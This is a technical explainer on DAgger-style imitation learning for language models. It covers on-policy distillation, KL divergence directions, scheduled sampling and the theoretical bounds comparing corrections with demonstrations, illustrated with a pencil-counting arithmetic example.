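# On-policy distillation and human edits as DAgger-style training for language models

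## What is DAgger, and what would its counterpart for a language model be?

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a method of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The learner acts on its own, and the expert then says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the method and tested it on a racing game, a platform game and handwriting recognition.

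Two ways of training language models closely resemble DAgger. In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes a text and a "teacher" model, usually a stronger one, gives probabilities for the next token at each point. In human correction, a person revises a model's draft or replaces an action that a model proposed. Both kinds of data record good behaviour in situations that a model created. Training on this data might keep a model's behaviour close to that of people, or it might only teach the model what to do in those situations. The difference matters to anyone who would trust a model because it resembles people.

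### A slip and what follows it

Seven boxes hold twelve pencils each, nine of the pencils are broken, and five children share the rest equally. Suppose a language model is asked how many pencils each child gets, and it begins with "7 × 12 = 74". The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so it now has to continue from the wrong product. The worked solutions it learned from have 84 at that point, so they don't directly show what to write after 74. The model might write "Wait" and multiply again. It could just as easily subtract nine from 74, divide 65 by five and report 13 pencils each, which is a whole number but the wrong answer.

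In imitation learning, a policy is the rule by which a model or person chooses the next token or action, given what has gone before. A state is everything the policy sees when it chooses. For a text model, that is the prompt and the text so far, or prefix. A rollout is one complete text or sequence of actions that a policy produces. The slip put the model in a state that did not occur in any rollout in its training data.

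The simplest way to imitate an expert is behaviour cloning, which splits the expert's demonstrations into state-action pairs and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual loss as the negative log of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. For a language model, behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. The expert can also be another model. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a student model on complete texts written by a teacher model is also behaviour cloning.

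Cloning is prone to compounding error because a policy's own choices determine its later states. The first deviation from the expert may come from having too few demonstrations or a network too small to copy them exactly. It leads to a state that resembles the training data a little less, where the next deviation is a little more likely. In text generation, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called the underlying mismatch exposure bias. During training the model predicts each word from earlier words in the data, but in use it predicts from words it generated itself.

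Errors compound when one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Long tasks can fail often even without this effect. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, though its hundredth step is no riskier than its first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for compounding in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, had them keep a running sum over many turns, and rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier sums was wrong. The larger that share, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, and increasing model size did not eliminate the drop. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier sum was wrong.

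But reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each draft before solving the problem afresh. On ten of the harder problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18% and that of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. Most of the models still lost accuracy when told outright that the draft was wrong. This result can be reconciled with that of Sinha and colleagues because their reasoning models never referred back to their old sums, whereas a model told to check a draft has to read it.

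These results also suggest that unfamiliarity is only part of the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions, and more than three quarters of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context. Sinha and colleagues' explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a text with errors in it is likely to contain more. A driving model that leaves the road fails because its training never covered that situation, but a language model has seen plenty of bad arithmetic and may produce more of it. Examples of what a competent writer does after a mistake would address either problem.

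### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues start from a result about cloning. If a cloned policy errs with some small probability on the states an expert visits, the worst-case number of extra mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, because a slip can come at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, independent errors would add up to a tenth of a mistake on average, while the worst-case bound allows ten. With DAgger, the number of extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the task's length, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the learner's slips and that the learner copies the expert well on the states it reaches itself.

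The procedure runs in rounds.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. A mixture of expert and learner performs the task. At each step the expert's action takes effect with probability β, and otherwise the learner's does.
3. The expert labels every state that the mixture visited with the action they would take there.
4. The new pairs of state and label join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
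5. A new policy learns from the whole collection, β shrinks, and the procedure returns to step 2. After the last round, the policy that does best on validation wins.

Step 3 is the most important. The expert provides the label even where the learner was in control, so the learner's actions affect which states enter the data but not how they are labeled. The mixture in step 2 is optional and is meant to keep poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy will never see. The simplest schedule often worked best, with the expert in full control in the first round and the learner in full control afterwards. The aggregation in step 4, which gave the method its name, makes each new policy the best in hindsight for all the states seen so far, and the proof of the guarantee relies on this.

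In the racing game, a human expert steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and the learner had to steer from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. More demonstrations did not help the cloned policy, because good laps are much alike and none shows how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. The gap in the demonstrations is even clearer in the platform game, Super Mario Bros., where the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The demonstrations therefore never included Mario standing right up against one, and the cloned policy got him stuck there. DAgger added those positions to the data, labeled with the planner's action, and the learner learned to get out of them.

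The handwriting recognition experiment is the closest to text generation. The program read a word letter by letter and used its guess at one letter to help with the next. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Cloning, which always supplied the correct previous letter during training, reached 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, and Ross and colleagues note that the learner's earlier choices affected only a small part of its input. When a language model writes a long text, its earlier choices make up nearly all of its input.

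### From steering to text

DAgger is straightforward to translate to language models in theory. In Lin and colleagues' version for text, the state is the partial text, the action is the next token, and the chosen token is added to the end of the text. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns using tools such as a code editor.

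| Part of DAgger | Driving a kart | Writing text | Acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The current game image | The prompt and the prefix | The task, all earlier actions and all tool outputs |
| Action | A joystick position | The next token | A whole turn, such as some reasoning and a tool call |
| What the action leads to | The kart moves | The token joins the prefix | The tool returns a result |
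| Expert | A human player | A person or a teacher model | A person or a teacher model |

Three things change when the learner is a language model instead of a driver. The first is that everything the model writes stays in the prefix. A kart that has drifted can return to the middle of the road and be in the same state as if it had never drifted, but a model that has written 74 in the pencil problem can't return to a prefix without it. The best available continuation is then an explicit correction, which still leaves a text that a careful expert would not have written. Such a prefix is a model-shaped state, meaning one that a model produces and an unaided person rarely or never would.

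The work of labeling also changes. A human driver can label a lap by steering through its images, but hardly anyone would supply the right next token at each of several hundred points in a model's answer. A teacher model can, because it computes its probabilities for every token of a student's text in a single pass. *On-Policy Distillation*, a widely read account by the AI company Thinking Machines, names DAgger as its inspiration. It compares cloning to watching a grandmaster, whose games never reach the positions a novice gets into, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. People give coarser labels, either by revising a finished draft (a human edit) or by replacing one action while a task is under way (an override).

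DAgger in its textbook form assumes that the expert has one definite answer for each state. Santana calls this assumption essential because it makes the comparison between learner and expert unambiguous. Text seldom has only one right next token. After the mistake "7 × 12 = 74", a good writer could continue with "Wait" or "No". A teacher model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so training needs a measure of the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the learner's.

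### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. Both compare the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each possible next token *a* and add up the results:

- Forward KL = sum over *a* of teacher(*a*) × ln [teacher(*a*) / student(*a*)]
- Reverse KL = sum over *a* of student(*a*) × ln [student(*a*) / teacher(*a*)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability of producing it, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL uses the student's probabilities as the weights, so it penalizes the student for producing tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce.

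An example uses the prefix that ends in 74 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The teacher splits nearly all its probability between two tokens that would begin to acknowledge the mistake, and gives 2% to "So", which would continue with the wrong number. A broad student spreads its probability across all three tokens, while a narrow student concentrates it on "Wait".

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
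|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| "No" | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| "So" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The broad student is the better copy by forward KL, even though it continues with the error 30% of the time. But the narrow student is better by reverse KL, although it almost never gives one of the teacher's two good replies. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard labels "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak in the teacher's probabilities.

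The labels describe a tendency that appears only when the student cannot match its teacher exactly, because both measures are zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The tendency also depends on the teacher. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), as the teacher's probabilities approach a uniform distribution over all tokens, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and loses its tendency to favor a single peak.

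*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) separates the direction of the KL from the choice of whose text the student trains on. Both forward and reverse KL can be computed on a teacher's prefixes (off-policy training for the student) or on the student's own (on-policy training). DAgger is about the choice of prefixes, so a method's resemblance to it depends on whose prefixes the student trains on, not on the direction of the KL.

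### A near miss: scheduled sampling

Before teacher models were common, researchers tried to reduce exposure bias using only human text. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) randomly chose, at each token of a training text, whether to show the model the true previous token, as in cloning, or one it had just generated. They favoured the true token early in training and the model's own token later. This looks like DAgger's mixture of expert and learner, and it does put the model into its own states.

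The label, however, was still the next token of the original human text, whatever the model had generated. Nobody had considered what should follow the model's own words. Ranzato and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Suppose the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the original is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk".

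Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, made this objection formal. A sound training objective should be optimal when the model matches the true distribution of texts, and the objective of scheduled sampling is not. For example, a language might have only two texts, "good morning" and "thank you", which are equally common. If the model always supplies the first word itself, that word is unrelated to the label for the second word, which comes from whichever text is being used for training. After "good", the label is "morning" half the time and "you" the other half, so the optimal policy is to choose between them with equal probability, whatever the first word was. With unlimited data, the method therefore trains a model to track its position in the text and ignore the text's content. If training still sometimes supplies the true first word, the optimum lies somewhere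 between this policy and the correct one.

Scheduled sampling still improved results. It raised an image-captioning model's score from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, and helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning contest in 2015. Huszár guessed that training had stopped before the flaw could do much harm. When Bengio and colleagues fed in random words instead of the model's own, the score still rose to 29.2, so part of the gain had nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. When they fed in only the model's own words throughout training, the score fell to 11.2. They attributed the fall to the difficulty of learning from a model that cannot yet do the task, but Huszár's objection also applies in full to this setting.

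In speech recognition the same extreme setting did well. It cut the error rate from 46.0% to 35.8%, close to the best schedule's 34.5%. The task was to label each short slice of a recording, and the right label depends on the sound, not on the label the model gave the previous slice. A fixed label is therefore correct in every state the model can reach. The handwriting test of Ross and colleagues has the same property, since the third letter of a word stays the same even if the program misreads the second. Some tasks with a stricter structure allow something similar. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a search model that gathers evidence in several steps, and the list of correct documents determines the right label after any mistake, without extra work.

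Open-ended text has no list of correct next words. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues judged it generally intractable to compute the best next word given the words a model had already produced. Scheduled sampling trains without that information, while on-policy distillation gets it from a teacher model and human correction gets it from a person.

### Who made the state, who gave the label, and what did they know?

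Three questions are enough to tell these methods apart. Who produced the state? Who supplied the label? And what did the labeller know?

| Method | Who produced the state? | Who supplied the label? | What did the labeller know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | The expert | The expert's own situation |
| Scheduled sampling | A human writer and the model, by coin toss | The human writer, beforehand | Only the original text |
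| DAgger | The learner, with some help from the expert | The expert | The state the learner reached |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher model | The student's prefix, and sometimes more |
| Human edit | The model | A person | The whole finished draft |
| Override | Mostly the model | A person | The task up to that moment |

The last question is the easiest to overlook, but it already applied to DAgger's Super Mario Bros. experiment. The expert was a planner that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move, while the learner had only features of the recent images. The planner's labels were right, but some of them may have depended on facts the learner couldn't see. Teacher models can have the same advantage. In one family of methods that Song and Zheng describe, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given the solution.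 A person who edits a draft has the advantage too, because they have read the whole draft before changing the first line. They know what comes after each sentence, which is information the model did not have when it wrote that sentence.

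## How does on-policy distillation put a teacher's labels on a student's text?

Knowledge distillation trains a small model to reproduce the behavior of a large one, usually because the small one is cheaper to run. In 2020, the dominant way to do this for text was behavior cloning on the teacher's texts. Lin and colleagues instead proposed ImitKD (imitation-based knowledge distillation), a method based on DAgger. The student writes some of the training texts, and the teacher labels every position in them.

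This can work only if the teacher continues the student's text better than the student would. To test this, Lin and colleagues had a small recurrent network, an older and faster type of model, begin translations from German and a larger Transformer finish them. The small network scored 28.6 BLEU on its own, the Transformer scored 33.8, and the joint translations scored 31.4, so the teacher made up a little over half of the difference.

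Each round of ImitKD starts with a new small batch of ordinary training pairs and replaces a share of them with the student's own output. That share grows as training goes on. The teacher labels the texts, and the student then takes a single learning step. Each label is either the teacher's most probable next token, much like the action given by DAgger's expert, or a probability for every token in the teacher's vocabulary.

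### The generalized objective

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, turned the choices behind ImitKD into adjustable settings. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), minimizes this loss:

- Loss = (1 − λ) × (average gap on texts from a fixed dataset) + λ × (average gap on texts the student has just written)

GKD measures the gap between teacher and student on a text by comparing their next-token probabilities at each position, given the same prefix, and averaging the results. The student-data fraction λ ranges from 0, which is ordinary off-policy distillation, to 1, where the student trains only on its own texts. ImitKD falls in between.

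The measure of the gap between teacher and student can be chosen separately. ImitKD used forward KL, but GKD also allows reverse KL or a blend of the two, the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. The blend compares each model with a weighted average of both, so it stays finite even where one model gives a token zero probability. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. They also started with students that had already had supervised fine-tuning, because a teacher's feedback is useful only on text of adequate quality.

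### Why no gradient flows through the sampling

Training computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. When a student generates its own training texts, changing its weights affects the loss in two ways. It changes the probabilities the student assigns to the next token after a given prefix, and it changes which prefixes the student produces. GKD's gradient includes only the first effect, because GKD treats the finished texts as fixed data, just as DAgger treats the states its learner has visited.

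Agarwal and colleagues give stability and reduced computation as their reasons. The second effect is hard to measure because picking a token is a discrete choice that can't be differentiated in the usual way, so training has to estimate the effect from a sample of texts. Counting it also lets the student lower its loss by moving to prefixes where the teacher is easy to match, rather than by learning to match the teacher on the prefixes it already produces.

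*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) minimizes the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole texts. Each token gets credit for the probability the teacher assigns to it, relative to the student's, and also for the probability the teacher assigns to everything that follows. Some students, especially small ones, produced repeated phrases and other degenerate text that the teacher scored highly. The sum over later tokens also favored short texts, to the point that students gave empty answers.

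Gu and colleagues added three corrections. They computed each token's immediate effect exactly instead of estimating it from samples, and they divided the credit from later tokens by the number of those tokens. They also drew each token from a mixture with 20% weight on the teacher and 80% on the student. This is essentially DAgger's mixture of expert and learner, and it serves much the same purpose. Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable because it needs none of these corrections.

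### One score per token

Comparing full distributions is expensive, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more and the comparison happens at every position. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a cheaper version, sampled-token distillation, as the most widely adopted. It considers only the token that the student actually wrote:

- Score = ln teacher(token) − ln student(token)

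A positive score means the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and training makes the student more likely to produce it. A negative score makes the student less likely to produce it. Training treats the score as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

The teacher's half of the formula rewards the student for writing what the teacher would write. On its own, it would lead the student to always pick the token the teacher rates most likely. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the other half, subtracting the student's log-probability, adds a bonus for entropy, or variety. With both halves, the student does best by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly.

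The formula fits easily into software for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to do more of what earns a reward. In Thinking Machines' version, the student writes a text, the teacher returns its log-probability for each token, and the program subtracts the student's log-probability and uses the difference in place of the usual reward. If the software already penalizes a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, the change can take one line of code. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the open model families that use on-policy distillation. Kimi K3's developers use this difference in log-probabilities but clip it for stability.

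### A worked example

Suppose the student is working on the pencil problem, in which nine of the 84 pencils are broken, and writes "That's 74, so 65 work." The table treats each word as one token, ignores punctuation and uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's" | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 | Rises slightly |
| "74" | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 | Falls sharply |
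| "so" | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 | Falls sharply |
| "65" | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 | Rises slightly |
| "work" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No change |

The probability of "74" falls most, because the teacher would rarely have written it. The probability of "so" also falls, because the teacher would have begun a correction at that point. The correct number of good pencils is 75, but the probability of "65" rises because 74 minus nine is 65.

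Shao and colleagues show that the total push from one token is twice the size of its score, multiplied by one minus the student's probability for it. By that measure, two of the five tokens, "74" and "so", account for 96% of the push from this sentence. In real texts the push is also concentrated in a few tokens, though less so. When Shao and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a smaller one on math problems, the tenth of tokens with the largest scores accounted for about 75% of the total.

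The full-distribution version also considers the words that the student could have written instead. A model first computes a raw number for each token, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the push on each token's logit from one step of training:

- Forward KL: teacher(*a*) − student(*a*)
- Reverse KL: student(*a*) × [ln (teacher(*a*) / student(*a*)) + the reverse KL at this position]

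The next table applies these formulas to the position after "That's", with a vocabulary of three numbers. The last column shows what the sampled-token version does when the student writes "74".

| Token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Sampled "74" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "84" | 0.40 | 0.98 | +0.58 | +1.04 | +1.48 |
| "74" | 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.39 | −0.79 | −2.21 |
| "72" | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.74 |

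Both full-distribution versions raise the right answer and lower the two wrong ones. The sampled-token version lowers 74 but raises 72, even though 72 is also wrong and the teacher gives it the same low probability. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a negative score suppresses one token without specifying a replacement, so the other logits rise in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. Any single update can be wrong in this way, but the error disappears on average, because the student will sometimes write 84 or 72 at this point instead, and the average push over all three possibilities exactly equals the reverse KL column.

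A more lasting problem affects tokens that the student almost never writes. Suppose that after "74" the student gives "so" a probability of 0.998 and gives "Wait" and "No" 0.001 each, while the teacher gives them 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The forward KL push on "Wait" is 0.49, but the reverse KL push is only 0.01, because its formula multiplies everything by the student's own probability. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) makes the same point generally: this push vanishes as the student's probability for the token approaches zero. The sampled-token version has the same weakness, since it would reward "Wait" directly only about once in a thousand tries. A student that almost never corrects itself is therefore slow to learn to do so from reverse KL, however strongly its teacher favors a correction. For this reason, Thinking Machines fine-tunes the student on examples before distilling, to make the relevant tokens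 possible.

### Ice cubes in a frying pan

Thinking Machines gives a real example of the pattern in the pencil sentence. A question from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, involves ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, since the ice melts, but the student, a small Qwen3 model, treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model that answers the question correctly, then scored the student's text. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases that led the student to its mistake. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

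The teacher's scores show which step caused a failure. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives the whole text a single grade, so the student needs many attempts to find that step. But the teacher's scores don't measure whether the answer is right. After "74", the student learns to write "65" with more confidence. This is good imitation, because the teacher would also write "65" there if it had missed the mistake.

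### What a discount factor of zero leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count towards the credit for an earlier action. Thinking Machines sets it to zero, so each token's credit is just its own score. With a factor of one, each token's credit would be the sum of its own score and all later scores. The credit for "74" would fall from −3.7 to −6.2, which seems fair, since the mistake also led to the missing correction. But the credit for "That's" would fall from +0.2 to −6.0, although the word did no harm. The final "work" would keep its score of zero, because earlier scores don't count towards its credit.

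Over enough texts, the unfair blame on "That's" would average out, since many sentences that begin that way end well. Until then it adds noise, which grows quickly with the length of the text. Zhang cites worst-case bounds on the variance that grow with the fourth power of the length when later scores count, and with the square when they do not. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that summing later scores introduces a length-related bias, which Gu and colleagues had to correct. Thinking Machines concedes that a factor above zero is more correct mathematically, but found that it did not improve results.

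The teacher's labels don't link a harmless-looking choice to the trouble it causes later. Suppose the student opens with "I'll do this in my head." A teacher that is good at arithmetic might often open the same way, so the sentence gets almost no penalty. The student then makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made. It is penalized for those mistakes but never learns to avoid the opening. The teacher's probabilities reflect what works for the teacher, and a weaker model may need a more cautious approach. DAgger has the same limitation because it also trains the learner to copy the expert's action in each state, whether or not the learner can carry out the rest of the plan.

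### Where distillation departs from DAgger

Unlike DAgger, on-policy distillation usually discards each batch of student text after learning from it. Lin and colleagues stopped aggregating data because an ever-growing dataset makes each round slower. Sampled-token distillation has a further reason to discard old batches, because each score depends on the student's probabilities and goes out of date as soon as those probabilities change. An expert's action in a given state, by contrast, stays correct however much the learner changes.

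The label also differs from DAgger's, because the teacher gives a full set of probabilities or a score instead of an action. Li and colleagues compare the main training methods by where each gets its states and labels, and by how much weight it puts on each label.

| Method | States from | Labels from | Weight on each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The teacher | The teacher | 1 |
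| Reinforcement learning | The student | The student | How much better than expected the result was |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The student | ln teacher − ln student |
| DAgger | A mixture of teacher and student | The teacher | 1 |

A "label" here is the action whose probability training adjusts. By this definition, on-policy distillation has more in common with reinforcement learning than with DAgger, because the teacher only scores the words the student wrote.

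This row of the table describes reverse KL, and forward KL gives a different result. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that the forward KL gradient at a given prefix equals the average gradient from fine-tuning on tokens drawn from the teacher. If the student wrote the prefix, this matches DAgger, where the expert demonstrates what to do in states the learner reached. The direction of the KL therefore determines whether the teacher demonstrates the next token or grades the student's, while the choice of prefixes determines where the student gets this help. GKD with forward KL and λ set to 1 is the closest of these methods to DAgger.

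Li and colleagues' method is named after DAgger but differs from it in other ways. It runs for five rounds and trains on a fresh batch of tasks in each. The teacher takes every turn in the first round, and its share of the turns then falls to 60% and stays there. The student therefore has less influence on the states than in on-policy distillation, where it writes everything.

### Why a person cannot fill in the scores

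The last departure is that a model replaces the human expert, which is unavoidable for reverse KL. Scoring "74" requires the probability that the expert would write "74" at that point. A person's sentence shows which words they chose but not how likely they were to choose others, and they can't reliably estimate those probabilities. Small errors matter because the score uses logarithms. Mistaking a chance of one in a hundred for one in a thousand changes the score by 2.3, nearly the whole penalty on "so" in the example.

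Counting what many people write would not help much. If a thousand people continued the same prefix, a word with a probability of 1% would appear about ten times, which gives only a rough estimate. People would also have to repeat the exercise at every token of every new text, since a student's mistakes create prefixes that nobody has written before. A model trained on human writing could supply the probabilities instead, but then the labels would again come from a model, and they would be only as good as its guesses about how people would continue after a mistake they would not have made.

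Li and colleagues point out that GPT and Gemini do not provide the probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, although they can still act as DAgger's expert by producing the next action. A person is in the same position. Zhao and colleagues' result explains why the expert's words are enough to estimate forward KL but not reverse KL, which requires the expert's probability for words that the student produced. A human correction supplies one expert word or passage for the prefix that the person was given.

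## When does theory say that corrections beat demonstrations?

Corrections are harder to collect than demonstrations because the learner has to act first. The classic argument for corrections uses two bounds on how much worse a learner can do than its expert. Ross and colleagues give both bounds, and each takes only a few steps to derive.

### The two classic bounds

In a task of T steps, each step can add a loss between 0 and 1. A cloned policy picks the wrong action at an average rate of e on the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy is where the expert would be, so that rate applies, and the chance of a mistake anywhere in the task is at most Te. After a mistake, nothing in the policy's training limits the damage, so it can lose up to T. The expected loss is therefore at most T × Te, or T²e. With T at 100 and e at 0.001, this is the worst-case figure of ten given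 earlier.

A late mistake can affect fewer later steps, so a more careful count gives about half as much. Some tasks come close to this lower figure. For example, if a learner has to copy a 0 or a 1 from each position to the next, one slip makes every later digit wrong until a second slip reverses it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a problem of this type gives 4.7 wrong digits in 100, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own position.

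The bound for DAgger comes from comparing a series of runs that hand the task over one step at a time. In the first run, the expert takes every step. In the second, the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, and so on until the learner takes every step. Each run differs from the previous one only in who takes one step, with the expert in charge afterwards. If a single wrong step adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over straight after it, then each extra step for the learner adds at most u times its chance of a mistake at that step. The total over T steps is at most uTe. If u is 2, this is 0.2, a fiftieth of the bound for cloning.

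The gain therefore depends on recoverability, which is high when u is small. If nobody can repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, in which case DAgger's bound equals cloning's.

The error rate e also means different things in the two bounds. For cloning it is measured on the expert's states, while for DAgger it is measured on the learner's own states, which may be harder to learn. In the example, DAgger keeps its advantage until its error rate reaches 5%, fifty times the rate for cloning. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies loses no more than uTe plus a constant. Here e is the error rate of the single policy that does best, in hindsight, on the states from all the rounds. The guarantee is weak if no policy available to the learner does well on all those states.

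### What the log loss changes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the gap between the bounds comes from how the older analysis counts errors. That analysis bounds the mistakes per step, then multiplies by T to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, using the log loss, which is the usual loss for cloning. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so minimizing this loss means choosing the policy that gives the complete demonstrations the highest probability.

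The chance that learner and expert disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because they share every state up to the first disagreement. What the learner achieves on the expert's runs therefore carries over to its own without an extra factor of T. For an expert with one definite action in each state, the guarantee is:

- Expected loss ≤ 8 × R × ln(2M/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, M is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With R at 1, a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.015, whether the runs have 100 steps or 100,000.

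The guarantee requires the total reward to stay bounded. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, R is 1. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss can grow in proportion to length, as DAgger's bound does. The guarantee also requires realizability, which means that the set of candidates contains the expert. Finally, M must not grow with length, which is plausible for a language model because it uses the same weights at every token.

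Grading only the final answer also shrinks the gap between cloning and DAgger. A departure can then lose at most 1 point instead of T, so the cloning bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. DAgger's bound is still lower, but only by a factor of 1/u, where u is now at most 1. If the worst slip lowers the expert's chance of success by 0.1, u is 0.1 and DAgger's bound is 0.01.

For any length T and any number of demonstrations n, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a single mistake loses at most 1 unit of reward. Every method, interactive or not, loses at least some constant times T/n on this problem. So no interactive method can improve on cloning's guarantee for all problems at once, but one may still do much better on a particular problem.

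Foster and colleagues give three examples of their own. DAgger can help when the learner has a separate policy for each step, or when the expert's first action is hard to copy but any damage is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that explores can also gain by visiting an informative state that the expert never enters. They call the last two examples somewhat contrived.

Writers and teacher models can continue the same text with different words, and the guarantee is weaker for such experts. Halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Interaction again brings no improvement that holds for every problem.

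In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, a cloned policy's loss did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow when a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. A cloned policy therefore avoids the growth only if the skill itself does not get harder as the text gets longer.

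### Expensive labels and noisy experts

Foster and colleagues count whole runs, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled steps. Their variant of DAgger picks one state at random from the learner's run and asks the expert to label only that state. This variant has a better guarantee than cloning if such a label costs well under R/u times as much as one step of a demonstration, or well under 50 times as much when R is 100 and u is 2. On several of four simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The proof assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

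This way of counting matters little for a teacher model that labels every token in one pass, but it matters more when people provide the labels. Someone who replaces one of an agent's actions doesn't have to demonstrate the rest of the task, but does have to read what came before, so the label takes more work.

Experts also make mistakes, and this gives interaction a much larger advantage. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a learner can match the best behavior of an expert that sometimes takes a bad action at random. If the expert makes a mistake on 5% of steps, only about one demonstration in 170 gets through 100 steps without one. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn by watching alone grows exponentially with their length. A learner that acts for itself can reach the late steps without the expert's mistakes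 and ask for labels there, so the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially.

The general result assumes that the learner is given the rate and pattern of the expert's slips. Otherwise, the proof requires that the expert have one right action per state and that its slips be neither too frequent nor concentrated on one wrong action. A teacher that systematically follows a student's error does not meet these conditions.

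Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert whose tokens each had a 20% chance of being corrupted. The model reached perfect accuracy with their method but learned nothing from cloning or standard on-policy distillation. Their method differed from standard distillation mainly in that the student always wrote its most probable token instead of sampling from its probabilities. The experiment therefore supports interaction, but not in the form that most developers use.

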